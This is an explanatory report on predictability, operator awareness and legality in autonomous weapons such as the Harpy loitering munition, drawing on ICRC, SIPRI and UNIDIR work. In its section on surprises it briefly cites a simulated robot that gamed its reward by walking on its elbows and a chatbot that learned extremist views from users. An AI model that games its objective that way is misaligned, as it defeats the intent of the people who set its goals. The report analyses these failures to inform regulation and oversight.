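# Predictability and operator awareness in autonomous weapons: monitoring design and checks during targeting

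## What is an autonomous weapon, and what does its operator know?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that selects and attacks targets without further human intervention after a person activates it. Armed forces have had such weapons for decades, mostly to shoot down incoming missiles and to destroy radars. UN texts call them "lethal autonomous weapons systems" (LAWS), and governments have argued for more than ten years over how far to restrict them. Much of that argument is about how much the people who use such a weapon can know beforehand about what it will do, and how much they can still find out once it is running.

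### From launch to strike

The Harpy, an Israeli weapon for destroying air-defence radars, is one of the simplest examples of an autonomous weapon. It is a loitering munition, a small uncrewed aircraft that carries a warhead, circles over an area until its sensors find a target, and then dives into it. Its manufacturer, Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), advertises it as a "fire and forget" weapon in the brochure *HARPY* (2025) and says on its product page that crews can launch it without prior intelligence on the target's location.

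The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a Washington think tank, notes that before launch a person chooses the area in which the munition may attack and the range of radio frequencies that will count as a target. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes what happens after launch. The munition flies to the area by satellite navigation or along a stored route, then switches on a seeker that detects radar emissions. Stored rules can rank the possible targets, and if the preferred kind is missing, the munition moves on to a secondary one. It then dives at the target. Most weapons of this type destroy themselves if they find no suitable target.

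All this can take hours. The Harpy can stay in the air for more than two and a half hours, according to Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), and the newer Harpy NG can stay up for nine, according to SIPRI.

The person who launched the munition knows the search area, the frequencies, the ranking rules, the maximum flight time, and the intelligence available at launch, but not which radar it will hit, when, or what will be next to that radar by then. A mobile radar could park beside a clinic in the second hour of the flight, and a seeker tuned to radar signals would not detect the clinic.

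Scharre compares the Harpy with the HARM, an American anti-radar missile that flies for about four and a half minutes and that crews have to fire at a known or likely radar. A person firing a HARM can consider that particular radar and what is near it, while a person launching a Harpy can only consider whether attacking radars across a wide area is justified in general. The two weapons could have identical seekers and targeting software, but with the Harpy, more time and distance separate the person's judgement from the explosion. It may not be possible to recall a Harpy in flight, so launching one amounts to deciding to use lethal force before anyone can identify the specific target. The damage is limited because each munition can hit only one wrong target.

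This is how the Harpy is designed to work, not an account of an actual strike. Bode and Watts (2023) catalogued 24 loitering munitions in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* and note that it remains unclear whether anyone has fielded weapons like the Harpy in autonomous mode. The design is on the market, though. Airforce Technology's *Palladyne AI gains US rights to IAI’s HARPY, HAROP, Mini HARPY systems* describes an agreement under which an American company will build the Harpy and its relatives and market them to the US military.

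### A definition by function

Most discussions start from the definition given by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published in October 2025 and since updated, defines autonomous weapons as those that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. After a person activates the weapon, its software compares information from its sensors, such as heat, movement, shape or a radar signal, with a target profile, which is a general description of a type of target. A match triggers the strike. The Harpy's profile is a range of radar emissions; another weapon's might be the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle. Users therefore do not choose, and probably will not know, which specific object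 or person triggers the strike.

The definition does not depend on how sophisticated a weapon is or whether its software uses artificial intelligence. It includes landmines but excludes many sophisticated systems, such as weapons that only navigate by themselves and missiles that lock on to a target a person has already picked.

*A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026), a US Army War College monograph, starts from the US military's nearly identical definition but argues that people always control these weapons, because people design them, give them their missions and determine when and where to use them. Deveraux thinks the fixation on what an operator can do after activation gives a false picture of how much humans are involved. He seems right about responsibility, since somebody launched the Harpy with limits that somebody chose. But the ICRC, which also holds that a human always decides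 to launch, finds that this human still cannot say what the weapon will strike.

A remotely piloted drone is not an autonomous weapon. The aircraft may fly and navigate by itself, but a remote operator picks the target and releases the weapon.

Software that only recommends targets is harder to distinguish from an autonomous weapon. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, distinguish the two by who makes the decision about a particular target. An autonomous weapon carries out a general decision that people made in advance, such as "attack radars of this type here". Decision-support software gives information to a person who then decides about this radar. If decision-support software wrongly labels a civilian as a combatant, harm follows only if someone believes the label and acts on it, whereas the same mistake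 in an autonomous weapon leads directly to an attack unless something prevents it.

The same product is often an autonomous weapon in one mode and not in another. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the Patriot, the American air-defence missile system. In manual mode an operator decides whether to engage the target that the system has selected, while in "auto-fire" mode the system engages it independently. IAI likewise sells a loitering munition that offers fully autonomous operation as an option alongside "man in the loop". An operator who has lost track of the mode therefore no longer knows whether the weapon is autonomous.

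### What is in use

The best-known count, now old, is SIPRI's finding of 154 existing systems with autonomy in some aspect of targeting, cited in the ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019). Of these, 49 met the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon, and 50 used automatic target recognition only to advise a human operator.

Most of the weapons that meet the definition are defensive. Close-in weapon systems protect ships and bases by shooting down missiles, rockets and mortar rounds at short range. Active protection systems do the same for tanks and other armoured vehicles. In both cases people have little time to react to the incoming projectile, which is why militaries accepted autonomy here first. Some loitering munitions also meet the definition, and so do mines, which are cruder.

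According to the ICRC's position paper, militaries typically use all these weapons except mines against targets that are military by their nature, such as missiles, radars and warships. Civilians are mostly absent, or the users put up barriers to keep them out. Many of the weapons stay fixed in one place, and almost all have an operator who supervises them in real time and can intervene. Armed forces have used mines with far less restraint, and the harm to civilians led states to write special treaties about them.

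Loitering munitions fit this description less well, because they move about and search. For a long time, few of them chose their own targets. In 2017 SIPRI could identify only four operational models, all Israeli, that could find, track and attack targets with full autonomy. Germany, Britain and the United States had each started developing similar weapons and dropped them, partly for cost and technical reasons and partly because the weapons were controversial. The US Air Force was reportedly reluctant to own a weapon it could not control at all times. Bode and Watts found that manufacturers still advertised most models as requiring an operator to authorise each strike and allowing the operator to call it off. They also warned that open sources reveal little about how much control operators actually exercise.

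Use has spread since 2023. *Clear Warning* (2026), from the London defence institute RUSI, describes the Iran war that began in February 2026 as the first major war between states in which both sides used loitering munitions and drones from the outset. This is evidence of how many were used, but it doesn't show whether people or machines selected the targets. *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, an episode of the policy podcast ChinaTalk, offers a more direct sign of change. It describes munitions that fly to an area and run an image classifier until it detects a Russian tank, with early versions appearing in Ukraine amid heavy jamming. Such a classifier is much harder to predict than a radio-frequency filter. The ICRC lists the widening range of target types and situations among the trends that could erode the present limits.

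### Where the weapon enters an attack

Armed forces do not go straight from wanting to attack something to launching a weapon at it. They work through a targeting cycle, a repeated process that runs from setting aims to judging results. Ekelhof (2018), in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, who interviewed or talked with more than fifty military practitioners, explains the NATO version for planned attacks, which has six phases:

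1. **Intent, objectives and guidance:** the commander turns political aims into military tasks and sets limits.
2. **Target development:** staff analyse, check and rank possible targets, and produce a prioritised list.
3. **Capabilities analysis:** staff match each target with a means of attack and estimate the harm to civilians.
4. **Decision and assignment:** the commander approves targets and assigns them to units.
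5. **Mission planning and execution:** the unit plans in detail and carries out the attack.
6. **Combat assessment:** staff judge the effects, and the results feed back into the first phase.

The phases overlap and sometimes run backwards. Inside the fifth sits a shorter sequence with the ungainly abbreviation F2T2EA:

- **Find** a possible target.
- **Fix** its position.
- **Track** it as it moves.
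- **Target** it, by choosing the weapon and settling whether to attack.
- **Engage** it.
- **Assess** the effect.

When a target appears too late for the planned cycle, most of the process consists of this short sequence, which a crew may complete in minutes.

Blanchard and Bruun point out that autonomous weapons operate only in the execution phase. With the Harpy, the person's part in the short sequence ends at launch, and the munition finds and engages the particular radar in flight. Ekelhof thinks the debate focuses too much on this last stage. Target selection begins before the cycle does, when the North Atlantic Council, on which NATO's member states sit, approves broad sets of targets. It continues in the second phase, where staff vet the intelligence and check the target against the law and the rules of engagement, often several times. Ekelhof's argument is strong for a known building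 or airfield. It is weaker for a radar whose position nobody has yet established, because staff can vet a type of radar and an area but not the individual radar or whatever is next to it.

### Control, and what the person in control has to know

The ICRC's 2019 report, which drew on a meeting with robotics experts, distinguishes several modes of control. Under direct control, a person constantly operates the machine, nearby or remotely, and none of its functions is autonomous. Under shared control, the person performs some functions and the machine performs others. The standard example is an armed drone that flies itself while a person aims. Under supervisory control, the machine performs the whole task by itself while a person watches and can give instructions, take over or stop it.

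Military writers more often describe human control in terms of loops. In Scharre's account, a human is "in the loop" if the machine stops after each task and waits for approval, and "on the loop" if it continues unless the human intervenes, which is the same as supervisory control. A human "out of the loop" cannot observe the machine and correct it in time. Most missile defences operate with a human on the loop, while the Harpy in autonomous mode operates with the human out of the loop.

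How well a person can supervise an autonomous weapon is limited by what they know. In its report, the ICRC calls for the supervisor to have continuous situational awareness, enough time to intervene, and a means of doing so, such as a permanent communication link. The usual account of situation awareness comes from the American engineer Mica Endsley, who divided it into three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next.

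An operator supervising a ship's missile defence reaches the first level of awareness when she sees a fast-moving track on her display and an indicator that the system is in automatic mode. At the second level, she understands that the track is an airliner and that the system has classified it as a missile. At the third, she predicts that the system will fire within seconds unless she stops it. Each level requires the one below it, but reaching one doesn't guarantee reaching the next. An operator can see every symbol on the screen and still not realise that the classification is wrong.

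State awareness is the operator's up-to-date knowledge of the weapon and its surroundings during an operation. Knowledge of the weapon includes its mode, its position, the health of its sensors and the object its software has currently matched to the target profile. Knowledge of the surroundings includes the people and vehicles in the area, whatever has moved since activation, and whether the target is still lawful. The operator needs both, because even perfect telemetry from the weapon will not show a bus driving into the area, and video of the area will not show that the software has matched the bus to the target profile. A person who launches a Harpy receives no new information about either after launch, and can only project what is happening from information that gets older by the minute.

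Scharre reduces control over machines that often lack real-time supervision to the ability to predict how the system will behave in its actual environment, including when it will fail, and the ability to correct it when it does. This leads to three demands on autonomous weapons. The first is predictability, so that the people who activate a weapon can foresee how it will function and what will result. The second is monitoring, so that operators can follow the weapon and its surroundings while it is active. The third is frequent checkpoints in the targeting cycle, when the system or a procedure makes a person examine the situation before the operation continues. In 2019 the ICRC suggested one such checkpoint, a safeguard that always alerts the operator early enough to intervene before the weapon starts an attack.

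## What makes an autonomous weapon predictable?

An autonomous weapon can do exactly what its designers intended every time and still surprise the operator who launched it. A requirement for predictability therefore means little unless it specifies what the operator should be able to predict: whether the weapon will work, how it works, or what will happen when it does.

### Reliability, process and effects

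In its 2019 report, the ICRC distinguishes reliability from two senses of predictability. Reliability is how consistently a weapon functions as intended, which in practice means how often it fails. Predictability in the narrow sense is knowledge of how the weapon carries out its task. In the broad sense, it is knowledge of what will result from activating the weapon in particular circumstances. These two senses can be called more plainly "predictability of process" and "predictability of effects".

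An anti-personnel landmine can be highly reliable, going off every time something heavy enough presses on it. Its process is also very predictable, since one sentence describes it completely. But the soldier who buries the mine does not know who will step on it, or when. It could be an enemy infantryman next week or a farmer in ten years. The mine can kill the farmer without malfunctioning, and making it more reliable would, if anything, increase that risk. The ICRC attributes the indiscriminate harm that these mines caused in most places to this unpredictability about who will trigger them and when. That harm led states to ban them by treaty in 1997.

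The ICRC applies the same analysis to anti-radar loitering munitions such as the Harpy. Even with a perfect seeker, one that detected every radar fitting its profile and never led the munition to dive at anything else, the user would know as little about the particular strike as the soldier who buried the mine.

*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko et al., 2025) cites the Harpy as an older weapon that behaves predictably because its tracking function is simple. The ICRC calls the same type of weapon highly unpredictable. Both are right, because the paper is describing the weapon's process and the ICRC is describing its effects. The difference matters for policy because the new rules proposed in the paper, for weapons that rely on machine learning, would leave the Harpy's user knowing no more about the target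 than before.

The ICRC notes that a system may also be unreliable, failing often, even though how it functions and its likely effects are predictable. One example is a gun that jams one time in ten, a nuisance that armed forces have long experience of handling.

### When understanding helps

*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), divides predictability slightly differently. It separates how consistent a system's technical performance is with its past performance, how well people can anticipate its specific actions, and how well they can anticipate the effects of using it. Consistency is close to what the ICRC calls reliability, and the ICRC's broad sense of predictability covers effects, but Holland Michel adds attention to specific actions. Someone can know every rule a machine follows and still not know what it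 will do next. His example is a drone that maps a network of tunnels by itself. The drone may work flawlessly, but nobody outside knows the layout of the tunnels, so nobody can say in advance which way it will turn. People use autonomous systems to deal with situations they have not seen themselves, so some of this unpredictability is unavoidable.

Holland Michel pairs predictability with understandability, the degree to which a person can grasp why a system does what it does. A system can have one without the other. Most drivers can predict what their car will do when they brake, but few could explain the electronics involved. A landmine is easy to understand, but nobody can predict whom it will kill.

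Understanding a weapon can partly make up for a lack of predictability, because it helps people reason about situations that nobody has tried. Suppose a crew have only launched a radar-hunting munition over open country and are now considering a launch near an airport. The earlier launches don't show how the munition would behave there. But if the crew know that the seeker responds to certain frequencies, they can work out that an airport radar in the same band would also match, and they can narrow the band or choose a different area. Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons, argues in a podcast that without sufficient understanding of a system, people lose predictability too.

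Understanding how a weapon works is not always enough to predict what it will do. A crew that knows how the seeker works may still not know where the enemy has parked a radar. Some software is also hard to understand. A neural network's behaviour depends on a very large number of numerical settings acquired in training, and nobody can explain that behaviour by reading the numbers. *Through a Glass, Darkly* (Marijan, 2025) describes one common remedy, the surrogate model. Engineers collect the network's outputs and fit a simpler, readable model to them, such as a short decision tree. The reasons the tree gives only approximate what happens inside the network, and some scholars call the result "ersatz understanding". A surrogate could agree with the network on ordinary cases but differ from it on unusual ones, which are the cases an operator needs help with.

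So Holland Michel does not accept either quality as a substitute for the other. Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, add that neither is static or universally measurable, since both depend partly on the user and the surroundings. A weapon will be more predictable to an engineer who helped build it than to a conscript with two weeks of training, even when both are looking at the same screen.

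### The same weapon in different surroundings

The ICRC states that an autonomous weapon's predictability depends not only on its technical design but also on the environment, how the system interacts with that environment, and how complex the task is. An aircraft's autopilot, for example, is much easier to make predictable than a self-driving car, partly because the sky contains fewer kinds of things than a street.

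A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the surroundings matter. Imagine a weapon that searches for military vehicles. It correctly matches 95% of the true targets it encounters to its target profile, and it wrongly matches 1% of the civilian vehicles. Suppose there are 5 true targets in the area and the weapon encounters every vehicle there once. On average it will make 5 × 0.95 = 4.75 correct matches. The number of wrong matches depends on the traffic:

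| Civilian vehicles present | Correct matches (average) | Wrong matches (average) | Share of matches that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.75 | 0.2 | about 4% |
| 200 | 4.75 | 2 | about 30% |
| 1,000 | 4.75 | 10 | about 68% |

In general, with *T* targets, *C* civilian vehicles, a correct-match rate *t* and a wrong-match rate *f*, the share of wrong matches is *fC* / (*fC* + *tT*). The hardware, the software, the number of targets and both match rates are the same in every row of the table, but the weapon's matches go from mostly right to mostly wrong as the number of civilian vehicles rises. At 475 civilian vehicles, half the matches are wrong. To reduce the share of wrong matches to 10% among 1,000 civilian vehicles, engineers would have to cut the wrong-match rate almost twentyfold, from 1% to about 0.05%.

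A buyer who hears "95% accurate, 1% false alarms" cannot tell how often the weapon will be wrong without also knowing what is in the area.

The 1% is an average, and the mistakes may not be spread evenly. For example, the weapon might wrongly match every flatbed truck of one particular model and no other civilian vehicle, and that model might make up one in a hundred civilian vehicles. The average would hold on an ordinary road, but if fifty of those trucks were parked in a village square on market day, the weapon would match all fifty.

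### Where the surprises come from

The calculation assumed that the two error rates stay the same, but in practice they can change with the surroundings. This happens even to weapons with simple, fixed rules. The ICRC explains that many air-defence systems fire at an object if its speed is within a certain range and it follows a certain kind of trajectory. The same rule will produce different results if a new type of friendly aircraft enters service and fits it. UNIDIR, presenting a later report by Holland Michel on the data that autonomous systems depend on, warns that these systems cannot always be expected to perform in real use as they did in development or testing.

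Machine learning also makes the process less predictable. In rule-based software, programmers specify how the system should respond to inputs. A machine-learning system instead builds its own model from sample data, so neither the developer nor the user knows exactly what it has learned. UNIDIR's *AI in the Military Domain* (2025) lists the quality, availability and biases of that data among the problems that can produce unpredictable and harmful outcomes.

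Machine learning models are often brittle. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe brittleness as a loss of performance, often rapid, when conditions differ from those in the training data, even in ways that a person would expect to be irrelevant. For example, a targeting model trained on forest scenes might misidentify vehicles in a desert. In their other scenario, developers train a model on many landscapes, then test it only in temperate parts of Europe and keep adjusting it until it does well there. The adjustments gradually fit the model to Europe, so it may do badly in the tropics even though its training data included them. A commander who asks whether the training data included jungle would get a truthful yes and wrongly conclude that the model can be relied on there. Both scenarios are hypothetical and come from a position paper, but brittleness is well documented in civilian AI.

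Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026), in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI*, explain why the mistakes look so odd. A machine-learning model outputs whatever is most probable given its training data. It may match or outperform people on average and still make errors that seem nonsensical to a human but are to be expected from the way it works. Holland Michel, by contrast, calls the failures of autonomous systems unforeseeable. Both can be right, because developers may be able to foresee that a model will make some strange mistakes, and perhaps roughly how many, without being able to say which vehicle it will misidentify. An insurer could use such an estimate because it deals with many cases, but the estimate is much less useful to an officer who has to decide about a single attack.

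A typical image classifier whose settings no longer change will give the same answer each time it receives exactly the same image. In use, it never receives exactly the same image twice, because light, dust and camera angle vary. Its answers are therefore hard to predict, since nobody can list in advance which variations will change them.

Self-driving cars provide some of the best evidence of how this works outside the laboratory. Cummings (2026), in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons*, studied them because armed forces do not publish the failures of their AI systems. She sorted crashes of self-driving cars in California in 2023 by cause. Half involved possible false detections, in which the car braked hard for an obstacle that did not exist and was hit from behind. Another 33% followed unexpected actions by other road users, 10% involved missed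 detections, and 7% involved planning mistakes. Developers had anticipated only the last two types, which made up 17% of the crashes, and the others emerged once the cars were on real roads.

The figure for false detections is less certain than it looks. It is based largely on the cars being struck from behind, which also happens in around 30% of crashes between human drivers, so some of these collisions may not have involved phantom obstacles. The cars also date from 2023, and companies have changed their software since. But the crash rate matters less here than the fact that engineers had not planned for the most common types of crash, even though they had tested the cars at length and hardly anyone was trying to make them fail.

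One of these crashes shows how ordinary such a failure can be. In San Francisco in 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a self-driving car operated by the company Cruise. The car detected her and braked, but still hit her, and she fell underneath it. It had no sensors that could detect her there, so it pulled over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. Each step is easy to explain in hindsight, but nobody had foreseen the sequence.

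With reinforcement learning, developers give the software a goal and let it find a strategy by trial and error, which produces a different kind of surprise. The ICRC describes a simulated six-legged robot that researchers rewarded for walking with as little contact as possible between its feet and the ground. The robot met the goal perfectly by flipping onto its back and walking on its elbows, which its developers had not intended.

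Most civilian systems stop learning before anyone uses them, because combining training and use leads to more errors. If a weapon kept learning after activation, the software selecting targets would no longer be the software that testers examined. Two initially identical weapons could also come to behave differently after one spent a week on the coast and the other in the mountains. The ICRC cites the civilian precedent of a chatbot that learned from its users and was soon expressing extremist views. Freezing the software does not solve everything, however, because its performance can still decline as conditions change, for example when the enemy buys new trucks or the snow melts.

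In a swarm, each drone or robot responds to the others as well as to its surroundings, which makes the swarm's behaviour harder to predict. As a rough measure of the problem, 10 drones form 45 possible pairs, while 300 form 44,850. Spazian and colleagues warn that hidden interactions between systems can create feedback loops, and that these may be more likely where the systems rely on machine learning. For example, one drone might mistake a lorry for a missile launcher and report it. Neighbouring drones that treat the report as evidence become more likely to classify the lorry as a launcher too, and their agreement then raises the first drone's confidence. Testing the drones one at a time would not reveal the problem, because each one followed its rules.

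An autonomous weapon is also harder to predict because the enemy wants it to fail. The ICRC cites research in which a few small stickers on a stop sign caused the kind of image recognition used in self-driving cars to classify it as a speed limit sign. One can assume that most people on a city street are not trying to do this, but in war the user has to assume that the adversary constantly is. This makes error rates less reliable. A wrong-match rate of 1% applies to vehicles that nobody has tampered with, and an enemy will look for whatever causes those errors and produce more of it.

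Simple weapons are also vulnerable to manipulation, because a process that is easy for the user to predict may be just as easy for the enemy to predict. Scharre lists the manipulation of a weapon's behaviour separately from hacking. An enemy who knows which signals attract a munition can manipulate it without accessing its software, for example by setting up a cheap transmitter as a decoy.

### Narrowing what can happen

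None of these sources of surprise can be removed completely, but users can limit them. UNIDIR's *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) summarises a scheme that SIPRI and the ICRC proposed in 2020, which divides the measures into limits on the weapon's parameters, such as the type of target, limits on the environment in which people use it, and arrangements for people to supervise it and step in. Supervision deals with surprises once they occur, while the two kinds of limits make fewer of them possible, as the imaginary vehicle-hunting weapon shows.

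Limiting the type of target lowers the rate of wrong matches. Few civilian objects approach a ship at the speed of an anti-ship missile, but many are roughly the size and temperature of a military lorry. Suppose a weapon searches an area containing 1,000 civilian vehicles and five true targets. If a narrower target profile cut the wrong-match rate from 1% to 0.1% and still caught 95% of the true targets, the share of matches that were wrong would fall from 68% to about 17%. However, engineers often narrow a profile by combining several sensors or using a more elaborate algorithm, and the ICRC warns that this added complexity makes a system less predictable. The weapon may therefore make fewer mistakes, but those that remain may be harder to foresee.

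Limiting the search area reduces the other term in the calculation, the number of civilian vehicles. If the commander can confine the search to a stretch of road with the same 5 targets and only 20 civilian vehicles, about 4% of matches will be wrong. A smaller area also makes it easier for staff to find out what is there.

Time limits have much the same effect where traffic is moving. If 100 civilian vehicles an hour drive through the area, a weapon that searches for two hours will encounter 200, and one that searches for ten hours will encounter 1,000. The middle and bottom rows of the table could therefore describe the same road with different time limits. A shorter search also leaves less time for the surroundings to change unexpectedly.

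Capping the number of engagements limits what Scharre calls damage potential, the harm a failing system can do before a person can correct it or it stops by itself. With a single-strike weapon like the Harpy, the cap keeps the damage small but, unlike the other limits, does not make the strike more likely to be right. If the imaginary weapon met the vehicles in random order and attacked its first match, it would still hit a civilian vehicle roughly a quarter of the time among 200 of them, and about two-thirds of the time among 1,000.

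All these limits depend on what people know when they set them. A boundary drawn around an empty stretch of desert offers little protection if the satellite image is a week old and refugees have since camped there. The limits also make some weapons less useful militarily. The Harpy is useful because crews can launch it without knowing where the target is, and they lose much of that advantage if they shrink the search area and flight time enough to make the outcome clear. Ships' missile defences lose less under such limits, because their targets are missiles flying towards the ship.

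### Shells and soldiers

Artillery shells go astray and soldiers shoot the wrong people, so much of the objection that autonomous weapons should not have to meet a standard nothing else in war meets is right. *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, points out that nothing less than a law of physics is absolutely predictable and that predictability is a matter of degree. Scharre grants that people kill civilians and their own comrades by mistake and that some deliberately commit atrocities. A munition that attacks only one kind of radar may well be easier to predict than a platoon of frightened young soldiers.

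Still, artillery and autonomous weapons involve different kinds of uncertainty. A gun crew firing at a crossroads doesn't know exactly where each shell will land, but armies have measured how shells scatter around an aim point, so the crew can draw a zone on the map and consider what is inside it. The user of an autonomous weapon is uncertain about which object the weapon will select, and a wrong match can occur anywhere in the search area, even many kilometres from the nearest real target. Artillery crews can also be wrong about what is in the zone, because civilians may reach the crossroads while a shell is in the air. But a shell is in the air for seconds or minutes, while a loitering munition can search for hours.

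A commander who sends a patrol into a valley to destroy any tanks it finds does not know which tanks it will attack, or where, or when. A commander who launches a loitering munition has the same uncertainty. But before anyone in the patrol fires, a person looks at the particular tank and may notice that an ambulance has stopped beside it or that the crew are climbing out with their hands up, even if the orders mentioned neither possibility. The weapon only compares its sensor data with a profile. If it is unsupervised, nobody considers the specific target in its actual surroundings before the strike, and this uncertainty distinguishes these weapons from soldiers. Landmines have the same uncertainty, which is why the ICRC's comparison with them is sound. Machine learning adds uncertainty about the profile itself, because the software may respond to features other than those its makers had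 in mind.

Scharre also notes that weapons with the same software have the same flaws, whereas soldiers make different mistakes from one another, and one who misreads a situation may be standing next to another who does not. If an unforeseen condition makes one weapon attack the wrong targets, every other weapon of that type in the same condition may do so as well, possibly until they run out of ammunition. Two forces could therefore have the same average error rate but very different numbers of errors on their worst days. A hundred soldiers who each make occasional mistakes will produce errors fairly steadily, while a hundred identical munitions could go for months without one and then all misidentify a flatbed truck at once.

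## Why does lawful use depend on predictability?

Only people, and the states and armed groups they act for, have duties under international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict. When a munition attacks the wrong lorry, lawyers therefore look at what the person who launched it knew, or could have found out, about what it would do.

### From the rules to a forecast

The main rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not joined it, but Schmitt and Thurnher (2013) point out in *Out of the Loop* that most of these rules are also customary law, which binds states outside the treaty too.

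| Article | Rule | What the user has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| 51(4) | Prohibits indiscriminate attacks: those that (a) the attacker does not direct at a specific military objective, (b) use a weapon that nobody can direct at one, or (c) use a weapon whose effects nobody can limit as the law requires | What the weapon will hit |
| 51(5)(b) | Prohibits attacks that may be expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated | Who will be near the target, and what the strike will achieve |
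| 57(1) | Requires constant care to spare civilians in all military operations | How the operation is affecting civilians |
| 57(2)(a) | Requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose weapons and tactics that minimise civilian harm, and to refrain from disproportionate attacks | Whether the target is lawful, and whether a less harmful method exists |
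| 57(2)(b) | Requires people to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is unlawful or the civilian harm would be excessive | Whether anything has changed |

Lawyers group these rules under three principles. Distinction means attacking only fighters and military objectives, proportionality means not causing excessive civilian harm, and precautions are the steps people take to get both judgements right.

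In its position paper, the ICRC argues from these rules to predictability in four steps:

1. IHL binds people. Article 57(2)(a), for example, applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack".
2. Those people have to judge distinction, proportionality and precautions in the circumstances of the particular attack, and they cannot hand the judgement over to a machine.
3. Once they have activated an autonomous weapon, they do not choose its specific target or the time and place of the strike.
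4. They therefore have to make their judgements beforehand, about strikes that they can only foresee.

If users cannot foresee what the weapon will strike and with what results, they cannot make the judgements the law requires and so cannot lawfully launch it. They most need predictability of effects. Predictability of process matters because it helps them foresee those effects.

Most lawyers agree that IHL binds people and that the users of these weapons do not pick the specific target. They disagree about whether a person must make every legal judgement, and whether anyone can make all of them before launch.

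The law of war already requires forecasting. Article 51(5)(b) concerns the harm that an attack "may be expected" to cause, so a gunner has to estimate what a shell will do to the place it is aimed at. The user of an autonomous weapon has to make that estimate for every object that might trigger the weapon.

### Every possible strike

The ICRC holds that users who activate an autonomous weapon must assess every strike it could carry out, whoever or whatever triggers it, throughout the area and time in which it is active. They must also allow for all reasonably foreseeable changes between activation and strike. The ICRC accepts that nobody can do this unless strict limits keep the number of possible outcomes small. On this view, the limits on targets, area and time that make a weapon more predictable also make it lawful to use.

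Suppose an officer wants to send a radar-hunting munition over 100 square kilometres for six hours. If only enemy radars far from any houses could trigger it there, she can assess the possible strikes almost as well as if she had picked a radar herself. If the area includes a town, she has to consider every street where a mobile radar might stop, at every hour, and who would be next to it, which is more cases than any staff could examine one by one.

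The type of target also matters, because the law's definition of a military objective depends on circumstances. Under Article 52(2), an object qualifies only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would offer a definite military advantage at the time. Tanks, warships and military radars nearly always meet this test. A civilian lorry that soldiers borrow to reach the front meets it only while they are using it, and a target profile can describe the lorry but not how it is being used. The ICRC compares two weapons. One responds to the signature of a type of enemy submarine, and a merchant ship is unlikely to set it off. The other looks for utility trucks that soldiers have taken over, and it could easily attack civilians fleeing in similar trucks.

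Lawful use is even harder to predict when the targets are people. Sensor data may look much the same for a soldier putting down a rifle to surrender and one picking it up to fire, and a wounded soldier can go from lawful target to protected person within seconds. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which an autonomous weapon could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law. It proposes a new treaty banning autonomous weapons that target people, which goes further than saying that existing law already forbids every use of them.

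The military advantage weighed in the proportionality judgement can change too. Schmitt and Thurnher note that destroying a tank far from the front yields less advantage than destroying one that is firing on friendly troops. A user might accept some risk to civilians because the enemy is attacking, but three hours later the enemy might be retreating, and the same risk might then be excessive.

### Unlawful weapons and unlawful uses

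A weapon can be unlawful in itself, or someone can use a lawful weapon unlawfully. A weapon is indiscriminate by nature if nobody can direct it at a specific military objective or limit its effects as the law requires. The standard example is a biological weapon that starts an epidemic among enemy troops, because nobody can stop the disease from spreading to civilians.

Schmitt and Thurnher contrast this with the SCUD, an inaccurate ballistic missile that Iraq fired in the Gulf War of 1990–91. The missile was not unlawful in itself, because Iraq could lawfully have fired it at troops in open desert. Firing it at cities was unlawful because it could not reliably hit the military targets there.

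They apply the same reasoning to autonomous weapons. People could lawfully use even a system that cannot tell a military vehicle from a civilian one if no civilians are there, for example against a tank formation in remote desert, or from warships on the high seas far from shipping routes. Using the same system would be unlawful on a road that carries both military and civilian traffic. They add that users must be able to keep the system inside the chosen area, and arguably within a time limit, since few places stay empty of civilians indefinitely.

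Schmitt and Thurnher condemn a weapon as such only if, given its intended use, people could not use it discriminately in any circumstances. The ICRC is stricter and requires a weapon to be capable of lawful use in all the circumstances that are normal or expected for it. Suppose a weapon is designed to hunt vehicles in both deserts and suburbs but works properly only in deserts. It would fail the ICRC's test, while Schmitt and Thurnher could accept the weapon and condemn only its use in the suburbs. The difference matters most in the legal review that states carry out before they adopt a new weapon.

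The ICRC also holds that opacity can make a weapon unlawful in itself. If a system's workings prevent users from understanding, predicting or explaining its output, using it is like firing blind. The concern is greater if machine learning can change how the system functions after an attack begins, because it may then use force in ways the user did not foresee. The paper treats complex swarms similarly because users could describe their behaviour only in probabilities. It concludes that such swarms would likely be indiscriminate by nature if they rely on machine learning.

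Gunners also work with probabilities, so probability cannot be the whole problem. But gunners know roughly how far their shells will scatter, and nobody can set comparable bounds on a weapon that rewrites its own targeting rules in flight. The ICRC's argument is therefore strong for self-modifying weapons, but weaker for an opaque weapon whose rules no longer change and whose users can reliably confine it to an empty stretch of sea. Those users cannot explain why it selects each target, but they can predict that none will be a civilian. They still need to be sure that the weapon will stay in that area, so even the more permissive view depends on some predictability.

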